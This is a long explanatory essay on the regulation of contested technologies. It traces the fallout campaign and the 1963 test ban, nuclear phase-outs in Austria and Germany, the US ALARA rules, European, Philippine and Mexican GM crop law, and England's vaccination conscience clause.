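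In 1957 the chemist Linus Pauling began a petition for an international agreement to stop nuclear tests, and in January 1958 he gave the United Nations the names of more than 9,000 scientists who had signed. The petition warned that every test would harm people all over the world, including children not yet born. Edward Teller, a physicist who had helped design the hydrogen bomb, replied that the danger to any one person was tiny, comparable to that of being an ounce overweight.

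Fallout could have posed a tiny risk to each person and still killed many people. Suppose it raised everyone's chance of a fatal cancer by 1 in 100,000. Hardly anyone would change their life over such a risk, but among the 3 billion people then alive it would mean 30,000 deaths. Pauling objected on moral grounds that the people who would die had never agreed to the tests. The calculation relies on what specialists call the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that harm is proportional to dose and that no dose is completely safe. American regulators later based their rules for reactors on the same model.

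The campaign's best-known evidence came from St Louis, Missouri, where a volunteer group of scientists and residents began asking parents in December 1958 to send in their children's milk teeth. A tooth takes up strontium mostly while it is forming, so one that falls out at seven records the fallout of several years earlier. In 1961 the physician Louise Reiss published the first results, which showed strontium-90 rising in children born as testing increased. The group eventually collected about 300,000 teeth. The survey showed parents that fallout was reaching their own children, but it measured exposure rather than illness, so it could not show that fallout had harmed any child.

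The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty in August 1963. In a television address ten days earlier, President John F. Kennedy conceded that the number of future cancers might seem small, but said this was "not a statistical issue" because the loss of even one life should concern everyone. The treaty was far more limited than that language suggests. It bans nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but allows them underground if no radioactive debris leaves the country's territory.

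The negotiators left underground tests out of the treaty largely because a ban on them would have been hard to check. Both sides could detect an explosion in the air with their own instruments, but small underground explosions were hard to tell from earthquakes. Washington wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet soil, Moscow offered three, and they did not agree on a number. Leaving out underground tests also helped win over American military leaders, who supported the treaty on condition that underground testing continued. Both superpowers later carried out more tests underground than they had above ground.

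The treaty was well targeted as a health measure. Average exposure to fallout peaked in 1963 and has since fallen by more than 90%, even though France and China did not sign and kept testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980 respectively. The treaty did little to advance disarmament, which was Pauling's goal. The campaign was also only partly responsible for the treaty. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had frightened the American and Soviet governments, and they hoped a treaty would make it harder for other countries to develop bombs.

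None of the three original parties has tested in the atmosphere since. Complying was easy because their weapons designers could still test underground, and no political party stood to gain from bringing fallout back.

### From accidents to the kind of society

Early critics of nuclear power in the United States argued mostly about engineering, such as whether emergency cooling would work if a large pipe broke. During the 1970s, opponents in many countries added objections that did not depend on how likely an accident was. One was that nuclear waste would remain dangerous for thousands of years to people who had never used the electricity. Another was that reactors could help countries build weapons, as in 1974, when India exploded a bomb made with plutonium from a reactor Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The Austrian writer Robert Jungk argued in 1977 that guarding plutonium from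 terrorists would require enough surveillance to turn a democracy into an "atomic state".

The sociologist Lau (1992), in *Social Conflicts about the Definition of Risks*, explains why experts could not settle the dispute over nuclear power by calculating probabilities. The owner of a plant risks an investment, while the people living nearby risk their lives because of a decision they did not make. Supporters in West Germany argued that a country with few natural resources had to accept the risk to compete. Lau thinks such appeals work only when the people who choose a risk are also exposed to it. Lau also notes that moral arguments persuade more people when campaigners connect them to scientific claims about harm, so the newer objections did not replace the argument about safety.

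The same objections had very different effects across countries. Protest in France was relatively muted, which some scholars attribute to the country's heavy reliance on nuclear power. Jasanoff, in *Technological Risk and Cultures of Rationality*, finds such one-off explanations unsatisfying and points to lasting differences in how countries handle conflict. Americans who oppose a government decision can easily sue, while Europeans are more likely to occupy the site.

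### Austria's finished plant

Austria had finished building a reactor at Zwentendorf, near Vienna, when Chancellor Bruno Kreisky called a referendum in November 1978 on whether to open it. Kreisky supported the plant and hinted that he would resign if the vote went against it, which gave supporters of other parties a reason to vote no unrelated to radiation. Voters rejected the plant by fewer than 30,000 votes, with 50.5% against. Parliament banned nuclear power the next month. Kreisky stayed in office and won a larger majority the following year.

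So the result is poor evidence that half of Austrians objected to nuclear power on principle. Yet the ban lasted: attempts to reopen the question in the 1980s failed, the Chernobyl disaster of 1986 ended them, and parliament wrote the ban into constitutional law in 1999. The ban is less impressive as a safety measure, because the utilities built a coal-fired power station near the unused reactor, and the ban doesn't protect Austrians from an accident at a reactor just across the border.

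### Germany leaves nuclear power twice

In February 1975 farmers, winegrowers and students occupied the site of a planned reactor at Wyhl, in south-western Germany. The winegrowers feared that vapour from the cooling towers would spoil their grapes. The authorities eventually abandoned the project. In 1979, days after the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, about 100,000 people marched in Hanover against a planned nuclear waste centre at Gorleben. Ernst Albrecht, the conservative state premier, concluded that the reprocessing plant proposed for the site could be made safe but was politically impossible.

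The Greens, founded in 1980, took the cause into parliament three years later. After Chernobyl the Social Democrats also decided to abandon nuclear power, while the Christian Democrats and Free Democrats continued to support it. Politicians were now divided by party on the issue, and the law began to change when the government changed.

Germany's coalition of Social Democrats and Greens agreed a phase-out with the power companies in 2000 and made it law in 2002. The law banned new plants and gave each existing plant an allowance of electricity it could still produce, based on a lifetime of about 32 years. Companies could transfer these allowances between plants, usually from older to newer ones. In late 2010 Angela Merkel's coalition of Christian Democrats and Free Democrats extended the plants' lives by an average of 12 years. The FES, a foundation close to the Social Democrats, put the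 final closure at 2022 under the 2002 law and 2038 under the extension.

The Fukushima disaster began on March 11, 2011, when a tsunami flooded the emergency generators of a Japanese nuclear plant. Within days Merkel's government suspended the seven oldest German reactors and ordered a safety review of all 17. It also appointed a commission on the ethics of energy supply.

### What the engineers found

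Germany's Reactor Safety Commission, a standing panel of technical advisers, had about two months to judge how the country's nuclear plants would cope with events worse than their designers had planned for. Blue Ridge Environmental Defense League's *Recent Events at Fukushima, Japan* (2011), a letter from an American campaign group, has a translation of the panel's findings attached. The panel considered a tsunami like the one at Fukushima practically impossible in Germany. German plants had more emergency generators than Fukushima, with at least two protected against outside events, and their designs left a margin beyond the worst flood expected in 10,000 years.

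The panel also found that the power companies had mostly given too little information to show whether batteries could help keep vital systems running through a blackout of ten hours or more. Four reactors had not yet been shown to withstand the crash of even a small military jet, and none had been shown to withstand the crash of an airliner.

These results gave little support for sorting the plants by age. According to the Federal Environment Ministry's *Reactor Safety Commission-report about nuclear power plants*, owners had fitted some older plants with extra emergency systems that made them highly robust in certain respects. UBA's *RSK-Bericht zur Überprüfung der Kernkraftwerke vorgelegt*, an entry in a German government database, notes that the panel made no specific recommendation on whether to close the seven oldest plants permanently.

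The panel did not set a pass mark, although *Raport komisji eksperckiej ds. bezpieczeństwa reaktorów* (2011), from the Polish research centre OSW, reported that none of the 17 reactors had passed. The panel's grades measured safety margins beyond the legal requirements, using criteria it had chosen in a hurry, without the usual scientific analysis. It also assumed, without checking, that every plant met the terms of its licence. The review therefore neither provided a technical case for closing all the plants nor showed that they were all safe enough.

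### The ethics commission's case

The second body, the Ethics Commission for Safe Energy Supply, had 17 members, including a cardinal, a Protestant bishop, a union leader, an industrialist and the sociologist Ulrich Beck, but no reactor engineer. In its report, *Germany's energy transition* (2011), the commission accepted that the risks of nuclear energy had not changed since Fukushima and that only people's perception of them had. It argued that people had learned from the accident that the assumptions engineers use to calculate the probability of an accident, such as the maximum height of a tsunami, can be wrong even in a rich, technically advanced country.

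Some members rejected nuclear power categorically. They argued that nobody can set a limit in space or time on the damage from the worst accident, and that nobody has the right to impose such damage on others. Engineers improve roads and buildings by learning from failures, but these members thought a reactor accident could do too much damage for society to learn that way. Other members compared nuclear power with the alternatives, since no energy source is free of risk. They concluded that renewable energy and greater efficiency could replace it with less danger to health and the environment. Both groups could therefore recommend closing the plants within a decade, as soon as less risky sources could replace them.

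The commission also denied that reason requires people to multiply the damage by its probability. It was right that people may give extra weight to a very large disaster, but the result depends on how much weight they give. Suppose a reactor has a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of an accident that kills 10,000 people, while pollution from a coal plant kills 10 people every year. The expected deaths per year are 0.1 and 10, so coal is far worse. Squaring the number of deaths before multiplying, to reflect a strong dread of disasters, gives 1,000 for the reactor and 100 for the coal plant, so the reactor is worse. Raising deaths to the power of 1.5, to reflect a milder aversion, gives about 10 and 32, so coal is worse again.

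Critics can therefore accept much of the commission's philosophy and still reject its advice. The argument from comparison depended on what would replace the reactors. The commission itself warned against replacing them with more fossil fuel or with nuclear electricity bought from neighbours. Germany expanded renewable power quickly but kept burning coal that the reactors could have displaced, and economists have since estimated the deaths and costs that followed.

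The categorical argument has a different weakness. A refusal to impose unlimited harm on others would also count against coal, because climate change causes damage that nobody can confine to one place or generation. A consistent opponent could reply that Germany should have abandoned both nuclear power and coal. That was possible in principle, but the government could not close everything at once, so it had to choose an order, and it closed the reactors first.

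Germany's parliament adopted the new phase-out by 513 votes to 79 in June 2011. Most of the opposition came from the Left party, which wanted to end nuclear power sooner. For a time, the parties largely agreed on an issue that had divided them for decades. Eight reactors closed immediately, and the law set closing dates for the other nine, the last at the end of 2022. When Russia's invasion of Ukraine cut Germany's gas supplies, parliament let the last three reactors run a few months longer, and they closed on April 15, 2023.

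### American regulation without a ban

In the United States, much of the fight took place in licensing hearings and courts, where opponents had to state their objections in terms the law recognized. In 1971 a federal appeals court ruled that regulators had not properly considered the environmental effects of new plants, which held up licences across the country for more than a year. In 1976 California barred new reactors until the federal government approved a way to dispose of their waste. Federal law leaves radiation safety to the national regulator, but the Supreme Court upheld the ban in 1983 because California defended it on economic grounds. The state's argument was about the cost of electricity, although the ban had grown out of worry about future generations.

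Standards also changed while plants were under construction. After a serious fire at an Alabama plant in 1975 and the Three Mile Island accident four years later, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) required changes to equipment that companies had already designed or installed. It also required emergency plans for the surrounding area. At Shoreham, on Long Island, the county government decided that nobody could evacuate the area safely and refused to take part in a plan. The owner agreed in 1989 to close the finished plant, which had cost more than $5 billion and never entered commercial service.

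Radiation rules set maximum doses. According to the NRC, its 1991 revision set the limit for workers so that their risk of dying from radiation-induced cancer roughly equaled the risk of death in other industries. The rules also require operators to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA), even below the limits. This principle follows from the linear no-threshold model, in which every dose carries some risk and so every reduction has some value.

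ALARA weighs the cost of reducing radiation doses against the benefit. In 1975 the NRC valued each "person-rem" avoided at $1,000 when deciding what equipment reactors needed to limit their releases. A rem is a unit of radiation dose, and a person-rem is one rem to one person or a thousandth of a rem to each of a thousand people. A company wouldn't have to install a $50,000 filter that spared 10,000 people a thousandth of a rem each, because the 10 person-rem avoided would be worth only $10,000. Critics object that in most other situations "reasonably" has no such number attached, so an operator can't tell when it has done enough.

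### Did regulation stop construction?

American utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they ordered in the second half of the 1970s, and ordered no more until 2008. Supporters of nuclear power often blame regulation, and they have some evidence. Plants begun in the 1960s often took five or six years to build, while many finished in the 1980s took more than ten. Redesigning a half-built plant is expensive, and opponents' lawsuits added to the delays.

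Utilities began cancelling nuclear plants before Three Mile Island. Demand for electricity had been growing by about 7% a year, but growth slowed sharply after the 1973 oil crisis, and many utilities no longer needed the plants they had ordered. High interest rates also made construction delays more expensive. If a company borrows at 12% and spends the money evenly over the construction period, stretching the work from five years to twelve raises the final cost by roughly half, even if it uses no more steel or labour. At 5% interest, the same delay adds only about a fifth. Delays caused by regulation therefore added more to costs when interest rates were high, so it is misleading to blame either regulation or economics alone.

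Later projects also had problems that regulation doesn't fully explain. Two new reactors at Vogtle, in Georgia, entered service in 2023 and 2024, about seven years late and at more than double the original estimate, although the NRC had approved the basic design in advance. Flamanville 3, in France, where the state has long supported nuclear power, was 12 years late. Safety rules contributed to the problems at both plants, but so did incomplete designs, faulty work and a shortage of people with recent experience. Regulation probably made American reactors much more expensive, but the evidence doesn't support the claim that their number would have kept growing without it.

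### Which decisions lasted

Higher gas prices after 2022 and concern about climate change led several governments to reconsider.

| Place | Decision against nuclear power | Later change |
|---|---|---|
| Sweden | After a 1980 referendum, parliament set 2010 as the end date | Allowed replacement reactors from 2011 and removed the limit of ten reactors from 2024 |
| Italy | Closed its reactors after a 1987 referendum, and voters rejected a return in 2011 | Government approved a bill in 2025 to prepare for new reactors |
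| Belgium | A 2003 law required all reactors to close by 2025 | Extended two reactors to 2035 and repealed the phase-out in 2025 |
| Switzerland | Voters approved a ban on new reactors in 2017 | Government asked parliament in 2025 to lift the ban |
| Taiwan | Closed its last reactor in May 2025 | Changed the law that month to allow longer operation |
| Germany | Closed its last reactors in 2023 | Chancellor Friedrich Merz called the exit a serious mistake in January 2026 |

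In an August 2025 referendum, about 74% of voters supported restarting Taiwan's last nuclear plant, but turnout was too low for the result to count. The government has since found that restarting two of the island's plants is technically feasible.

A government can easily repeal a ban on future reactors because it only has to permit them. A company must still find the money to build one. Closing a working reactor is much harder to undo, since staff leave and demolition begins. At Gundremmingen, in Bavaria, the owner blew up the cooling towers in October 2025. Germany's nuclear exit has lasted partly because reversing it has become very expensive, so its survival is weak evidence that Germans still think it was right.

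In May 2025 President Donald Trump ordered the NRC to reconsider ALARA and the linear no-threshold model, on the grounds that they "lack sound scientific basis" (AIP). The Energy Department dropped ALARA from its own rules in January 2026 without a direct replacement, according to the law firm Pillsbury. In July the NRC proposed dropping ALARA too, but requiring specific precautions that become stricter as workers' doses approach the limits. McDermott (2026), in *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation*, reported that the commission expected to finish the rule within months.

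The main dose limits would stay the same, and the NRC argues that it is only replacing a vague duty with a clear one. But the proposal would raise the limits for radioactive releases from plants, according to Nuclear News' *A closer look at NRC's proposed rule eliminating ALARA* (2026). Pappas (2026), in *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?*, points out that people living near nuclear sites could then receive higher doses than they do now. Pappas adds that at very low doses, scientists find it hard to distinguish cancers caused by radiation from other cancers. That uncertainty is as much a reason to doubt that low doses are harmless as it is to doubt the linear model.

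When American health officials relaxed the rules on recombinant DNA, they could cite new experiments on the hazard. The NRC's proposal instead follows a presidential order that named ALARA as a principle to reconsider and set a goal of quadrupling nuclear capacity by 2050. The NRC estimates that the whole proposal would save industry about $9.5 million a year, or about $100,000 per reactor if all of it went to the country's 94 power reactors. The estimate may miss larger savings for companies designing new reactors, but it gives little reason to think that ALARA is the main cause of existing reactors' high costs.

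## Genetically modified crops in Europe and elsewhere

Opponents of GM crops have kept them out of most European fields since the late 1990s, even though they could point to no accident comparable to the nuclear disasters at Chernobyl and Fukushima. European law helped them by requiring special approval for every GM crop because of how breeders had made it. People who objected to the technique for reasons other than safety could then fight it through a safety procedure.

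### From a safety law to a public dispute

The European Community adopted its first law on releasing GM organisms in April 1990. A company that wanted to sell a GM seed had to give one country's authorities an assessment of its risks to health and the environment. If those authorities approved, the other member states could object, and disputes went to a vote. A country could also suspend an approved product on its own territory if it had grounds to think the product dangerous. The law covered organisms whose genes had been altered "in a way that does not occur naturally by mating and/or natural recombination".

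At first few people took much notice. In February 1996 two British supermarket chains began selling purée made from GM tomatoes. The tins were clearly labelled, cost less by weight than ordinary purée, and sold well.

In March 1996 the British government admitted that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from cattle with "mad cow disease", after years of official assurances that beef was safe. The first American GM soybeans reached Europe the same year. Exporters had mixed them with ordinary soybeans, so Europeans could not easily avoid them. In February 1997 Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. Mad cow disease gave people a reason to distrust officials on food, and Dolly made them think about how far scientists might go in remaking living things, though neither had anything to do with GM crops.

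Between 1996 and 1999, the share of people who opposed GM food rose from 33% to 51% in Britain, from 46% to 65% in France and from 51% to 81% in Greece. About half of Greeks already opposed it before most of these events, so the events cannot have caused all of the opposition. Campaigners and newspapers also became much more active in those years, and the surveys cannot separate their influence from that of the events.

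The arguments changed as well. *Ethics in the Societal Debate on Genetically Modified Organisms* (Devos, Maeseele and colleagues, 2008) describes how officials had earlier dismissed any concern outside the scientific definition of risk. In France, anti-globalization leaders turned GM food into a dispute about food quality, small farmers' knowledge and their dependence on biotechnology companies. Prince Charles wrote in 1998 that genetic modification took mankind into "realms that belong to God, and to God alone". A few weeks later the scientist Arpad Pusztai said on British television that GM potatoes had harmed rats. The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, found the study flawed. By then, however, safety was only one of several objections, and people who believed the food was safe could still resent eating it without having been asked.

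### The moratorium and the laws that followed

Between March 1998 and spring 1999, the major supermarket chains removed GM ingredients from their own-brand products to keep their customers, although no law required it. The tomato purée also disappeared from the shelves.

From 1997, Austria, Luxembourg and others used the safety clause to ban GM maize that the European Union had approved. In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would block new approvals until the Union revised its law, and together they had enough votes to do so. Seven more countries promised greater caution. The resulting halt to approvals, which no statute imposed, is called the "de facto moratorium".

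The revised laws, adopted between 2001 and 2003, limited each approval to ten years and required companies to monitor a crop's effects after it went on sale. They also required labels on food in which more than 0.9% of an ingredient was GM, and records that let inspectors trace GM products through the supply chain. A new European Food Safety Authority took over the scientific assessment. Devos and colleagues credit the reforms with answering the public's demands for safety and information, though they note that Europeans remained sceptical.

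The moratorium ended in May 2004, when the European Union approved imports of a GM sweet maize. The United States, Canada and Argentina had already complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO). In 2006 a WTO panel ruled that the moratorium had caused undue delay and that the national bans lacked proper risk assessments. The panel did not decide whether the crops were safe.

Approvals for import resumed, but planting hardly resumed. The only GM crop that European farmers have grown on any scale is an insect-resistant maize approved in 1998. In 2018 they grew about 100,000 hectares of GM crops, while American farmers grew more than 70 million. Europe imported millions of tonnes of GM soybeans a year for animal feed. Many Europeans therefore consumed meat, milk and eggs from animals raised on GM crops, and the labelling law did not require anyone to disclose this.

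In 2015 the European Union partly addressed Torgersen's complaint that the law recognized only safety objections. It let countries ban the planting of approved GM crops for reasons such as land use, farm policy, or social and economic effects. Within months, seventeen countries and four regions, including Scotland and Wales, had opted out. Governments no longer had to invent a hazard to defend a choice about farming, but the change also reduced the incentive to develop GM crops for Europe.

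### One trait, three methods

Some herbicides kill plants by blocking an enzyme that the plants need to make certain amino acids. Changing a single letter of DNA in the gene for that enzyme can alter the enzyme's shape so that the herbicide no longer fits. A farmer can then spray the whole field and kill the weeds but not the crop. Breeders have three ways to produce such a plant:

- **Chemical mutation.** They soak thousands of seeds in a chemical that damages DNA at random, spray the seedlings with the herbicide and keep any that survive. The survivors have the useful change and many others that nobody chose.
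- **Editing.** They use a tool such as CRISPR, which cuts DNA at a chosen place, to change only the letter they want.
- **Gene transfer.** They insert a resistant version of the whole gene from another species, such as thale cress, a small weed.

The Confédération paysanne, a French union of small farmers, went to court with other groups to bring herbicide-tolerant crops made with newer mutation methods under the GM law. In July 2018 the European Court of Justice largely agreed with them. It held that all mutation methods produce GM organisms, but that the law exempts those with a long safety record. Methods developed mostly since 2001, including gene editing, were not exempt.

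| Method | Change to the plant's DNA | After the 2018 ruling | From July 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical mutation | One useful letter and many random changes | Exempt from GM rules | Exempt |
| Editing | One chosen letter | Full GM rules | GM rules, with a risk assessment adapted to the plant |
| Gene transfer | A gene from another species | Full GM rules | Full GM rules |

The first two plants could have the same altered enzyme. Farmers would then spray them with the same herbicide, and the same weeds would become resistant. Yet only the edited plant needed approval, which is a clear example of process-based regulation.

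The court treated gene editing differently from chemical mutation because breeders had used chemicals for decades without obvious harm, while editing was new, could change DNA in unintended places and might produce new varieties much faster. Those concerns justified caution in the early years. They are a weaker reason for a permanent difference, because breeders can check the finished plant's DNA for unintended changes. The rule was also hard to enforce. Inspectors can usually detect a transferred gene, but no test can distinguish a one-letter change made by editing from the same change caused by chemicals or nature.

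The United States decided in 1986 to regulate GM organisms under its existing laws. According to Devos and colleagues, a GM product faces stricter rules there only if it differs substantially from its conventional counterpart. American practice has been less consistent. For years the Agriculture Department reviewed many GM plants because of how they were made, specifically because their developers had used DNA from a plant pest, often the bacterium that carries new genes into plant cells. Canada comes closer to regulating the product itself. Its officials assess any plant with a sufficiently new trait, so herbicide-tolerant wheat produced by chemical mutation also needs approval there.

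### Europe relaxes its rules for edited plants

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation on plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026) divides edited plants into two categories. Category 1 covers plants that could also have arisen naturally or through conventional breeding. In these plants, breeders may replace or insert up to 20 DNA letters at a time and delete any number, with no more than three such changes in each stretch of DNA that codes for a protein. They may also add longer sequences from plants that could crossbreed with the crop. They may make up to 20 changes in total per copy of the genome, so species with several copies, such as bread wheat, may have more.

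Once the authorities confirm that a plant meets these conditions, the GM rules no longer apply to it. Every other edited plant goes into category 2 and still needs a risk assessment, an authorization and a label, and countries can still ban farmers from growing it. Plants with genes from species they could not crossbreed with stay under the old law.

The numerical limits measure how closely a plant resembles the results of ordinary breeding, which is only a rough guide to danger. Changing a single DNA letter can make a crop tolerate a herbicide, while a long deletion may have no effect. The regulation therefore excludes herbicide tolerance and the production of a known insecticide from category 1, however small the edit. Herbicide tolerance can lead to resistant weeds and heavier spraying, and insecticide-producing plants may harm pollinators.

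The European Parliament and Council concede that herbicide-tolerant crops can cause these problems "regardless of the breeding technique". Herbicide tolerance now triggers the rule, but only if the breeder used one of the newer methods. Crops given the same trait by chemical mutation remain exempt.

According to the European Commission, the regulation entered into force on July 16, 2026, and will apply from July 17, 2028. Until then, edited plants remain under the old GM rules. The delay may make little difference to shoppers at first. *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU*, by Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti, counts only about ten edited varieties with commercial approval in five countries, several of which relaxed their rules years before Europe did.

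Friends of the Earth Europe, in a statement published as EUbusiness' *New GMOs* (2026), objects that the law abolishes safety checks, traceability and labels for the new plants, and takes away farmers' and consumers' right to choose. This is partly right. The European Parliament's *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their food and feed* (2026) explains that seed bags must carry a label and that a public database will list the varieties, so farmers can still choose. Food made from category 1 plants needs no GM label, but shoppers who want to avoid it can buy organic food. Organic farmers may not use edited plants of either category, although the law tolerates unavoidable traces.

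The group also fears that companies will patent traits that could have arisen without them. The Brussels Times' *New EU genomic plant law provides for stricter labels* (2026) reports that traits occurring in nature will not be patentable, but a breeder may not be able to tell whether a useful mutation in the field is natural or a company's invention. The regulation requires developers to declare their patents but not to license them. It sets up a voluntary code on fair licensing and provides for a review of the effects on farmers and breeders after the first products go on sale. Farmers disagree about the law, and Copa and Cogeca, which represent European farm organizations and co-operatives, called it a "landmark decision", according to Agriland's *Rules on new genomic techniques adopted by European Parliament*.

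Labelling has also caused trouble in England, which relaxed its rules for gene-edited crops after leaving the Union. In 2026 a court found that the government had made the new regulations unlawfully. Within weeks, according to GMWatch's *Court papers reveal Defra's secret bid*, the government decided to keep its policy of not requiring labels.

### Golden Rice in the Philippine courts

Golden Rice is genetically modified to produce beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. A lack of vitamin A can blind or kill young children. The Philippine Rice Research Institute, a government body, says it received a permit for commercial planting in July 2021.

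In October 2022 Greenpeace and MASIPAG, a network of Filipino farmers, scientists and campaign groups, petitioned the Supreme Court for a writ of kalikasan, a legal remedy that protects the constitutional right to a healthy environment. The case went to the Court of Appeals, which in April 2024 revoked the permits for Golden Rice and a public university's insect-resistant eggplant, citing a lack of "full scientific certainty" about their effects. In August the court upheld the order against the two crops but modified other parts of its decision. PhilRice appealed to the Supreme Court.

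Manila Bulletin's *Philippines' genetically engineered crops development in limbo* (2025) reported in December 2025 that the halt was still in force and the appeal undecided. Davao Today's *MASIPAG flags biosafety concerns over approval of iron-zinc enriched rice* (2026) mentions Supreme Court rulings on the two crops but gives no date or outcome, so it is unclear whether the court has settled the case. The court has changed course before, when it stopped the testing, planting and import of GM crops in December 2015 and reversed that decision the following August, according to ISAAA's *USDA GAIN Releases Philippine Biotechnology Update* (2016).

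No crop, GM or otherwise, could pass a test of full scientific certainty. A court might still reasonably put the burden of proof on developers when the damage could be permanent. But the order halted the rice and the eggplant, which public institutions developed, and did not cover GM maize, the main commercial crop, which seed companies sell. Filipino farmers grew GM maize on 741,000 hectares in early 2025, up from about 11,000 some two decades earlier.

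This fits badly with some of the critics' own reasons. MASIPAG argues that GM crops will replace traditional seeds with corporate-owned varieties and trap small farmers in debt, but this applies much better to the maize than to a government institute's rice. MASIPAG also says that malnutrition comes from poverty, rising prices and falling real wages, which a new rice will not cure. It is right about the causes, but a child who lacks vitamin A now could benefit from the rice before poverty ends. Researchers have estimated how much health was lost because Golden Rice was delayed.

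In April 2026 the authorities approved another GM rice, with extra iron and zinc, which PhilRice developed with the International Rice Research Institute. MASIPAG demanded that they suspend it. ISAAA's *The Future of Food and Law II* (2026) describes a two-day event that ISAAA, a group that promotes biotech crops, and the trade body CropLife Philippines held for Philippine judges, including representatives of the Supreme Court. The judges heard about the safety and benefits of GM crops and visited a seed plant. The event is a strong example for critics who worry about corporate influence, whatever the quality of the science presented.

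### Mexico's ban on planting GM maize

People first domesticated maize in Mexico, and farmers there still grow dozens of native types. Wind carries maize pollen between fields, so GM maize can pass its added genes to these native types. Torgersen notes that scientists in the 1980s thought such gene flow was too rare to matter much, but later found it to be common. Critics took this risk seriously before most experts did, though a gene that spreads is not necessarily harmful.

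A court order has blocked commercial planting of GM maize in Mexico since 2013. In February 2023 President Andrés Manuel López Obrador also banned it in tortillas and dough and planned to phase it out of animal feed. The United States challenged the 2023 restrictions under the North American trade agreement. In December 2024 a panel ruled that Mexico had not based them on a proper risk assessment, and Mexico withdrew them within two months.

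In March 2025 Mexico amended its constitution to ban the planting of maize modified with techniques that overcome natural barriers to reproduction, such as gene transfer. The amendment describes maize as an element of national identity. Importing GM maize remains legal, and Mexico buys millions of tonnes of it from the United States each year, mostly for animal feed.

Mexico's constitutional ban on planting genetically modified maize is better targeted than the measures that lost before the panel, because pollen spreads from growing plants, not from food such as tortillas. But imported grain can still sprout if a farmer sows it. Many researchers suspected this route after scientists reported added genes in native maize from Oaxaca in 2001. The ban also doesn't cover conventional hybrids, which can crossbreed with native maize or replace it, and whether its wording covers edited maize with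 no foreign genes is open to dispute. Because the ban rests on national identity, it doesn't depend on a risk assessment, but new evidence about risk is also unlikely to change it. Repeal would need the approval of two-thirds of Congress and most state legislatures.

### Seeds, herbicides and choice

The critics' best arguments concern what happened where farmers adopted GM crops. In the United States, Bayer and Corteva together sold about 72% of maize seed and 66% of soybean seed between 2018 and 2020, according to the Agriculture Department. Farmers who buy patented GM seed generally agree not to save the harvest for replanting.

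Banning genetic modification does little to reduce concentration in the seed industry. The same companies sell conventional seed, and they can also patent traits produced by chemical mutation. Strict approval rules may increase their power. Regnault-Roger and colleagues put the cost of developing a GM product under European rules at several tens of millions of euros, which a university or small breeder can seldom afford. Merger control, public plant breeding and patent laws that let breeders use one another's varieties would address concentration more directly.

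The evidence on herbicides is mixed. The agricultural economist Charles Benbrook estimated in 2012 that herbicide-tolerant crops had added 239 million kilograms to American herbicide use since 1996, largely because weeds became resistant, while insect-resistant crops had reduced insecticide use by 56 million kilograms. Weight is a crude measure, since some chemicals are far more toxic than others. British field trials published in 2003 found fewer weeds and insects in fields of GM herbicide-tolerant beet and rapeseed than in conventional fields, but more in fields of GM maize. The researchers attributed the differences to the herbicides farmers used on each crop rather than to the genetic modification.

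European restrictions kept the main herbicide-tolerant GM crops out of the fields, which was part of what critics wanted. But they also discouraged insect-resistant crops that could have reduced spraying, and they still let farmers grow herbicide-tolerant crops produced by chemical mutation. A rule covering all herbicide-tolerant crops, however they were bred, would have fit the problem better.

Labelling meets the demand for choice better than a ban, which stops people who want GM food from buying it. Torgersen accepts the American argument that labelling has little to do with risk, but defends labelling as a way to make GM products acceptable. However, labels work only if someone keeps GM crops apart from other crops. An organic farmer whose maize picks up a neighbour's GM pollen may have to sell the crop for less. The strongest practical argument for a local ban is that keeping GM crops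 out of a region protects that farmer completely.

Some people object to GM crops only because they think it wrong to move genes between species that could never breed. A ban on gene transfer matches that objection exactly, and it would also match the views of many who told pollsters they would prohibit GM food whatever its benefits. But the objection does not cover a plant with one edited letter of DNA and no foreign gene. The distinction Europe drew in 2026 therefore fits it better than the one the court drew in 2018.

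## Vaccines: compulsion, conscience and party

Both supporters and opponents of compulsory vaccination have made it a moral cause. Supporters say everyone has a duty not to spread disease, while opponents say nobody may force a medical treatment on them or their children. Governments have often compromised by requiring vaccination but letting some people refuse. In the United States this compromise lasted for decades without dividing the political parties, but began to break down after the Covid-19 pandemic.

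### How much refusal a rule can allow

A person with measles infects 12 to 18 others on average where nobody is immune, according to *Measles Elimination Status* (Michaud, 2026). An outbreak shrinks only if each case infects fewer than one other person on average, so more than about 92% of people must be immune at the lower estimate and 94% at the higher one. Two doses of vaccine protect about 97% of those who receive them, so roughly 95% to 97% of people need both. Health officials usually aim for 95%.

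Measles can be controlled even if about 5% of children go without the vaccine, including those who can't have it for medical reasons. A conscience exemption can fit within that margin if few parents use it and those parents are spread out. In practice, they often live near one another and send their children to the same schools.

The duty to protect other people is a better argument for some vaccines than for others. Tetanus doesn't pass from person to person, so parents who refuse that vaccine endanger only their own child. American states require it anyway, usually in a combined shot with vaccines against diphtheria and whooping cough, which do spread.

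### England's conscience clause

Parliament made smallpox vaccination compulsory for infants in England and Wales in 1853. From 1867 the authorities could prosecute the same parents repeatedly. A prosperous family could pay the fines, but a poor one might lose its furniture or see the father go to prison. Many people resented the state's control over their bodies, according to *A vaccination romance*, a study of a pro-vaccination novel that Rider Haggard aimed at working-class objectors.

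The objectors had some medical grounds. Doctors often took material from one child's arm to vaccinate the next, which could pass on infections, including syphilis in rare cases. But campaigners also wrote about vaccination as a kind of defilement. *Anti-Vaccinationists and Modified Smallpox* (1909), an article in the medical journal The Hospital, complains that the campaigners' newspaper called vaccination a "filthy iniquity" and an "unclean fraud".

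The best-known resistance was in Leicester, where tens of thousands of people demonstrated in 1885 and voters elected local officials who stopped prosecuting parents. *Biographical Memoir of Mr. Wm. Tebb*, a campaigners' account, reports that the law had stopped working in about 120 towns and districts. That figure may be too high, but the government took the problem seriously enough to appoint a Royal Commission in 1889, which sat for seven years.

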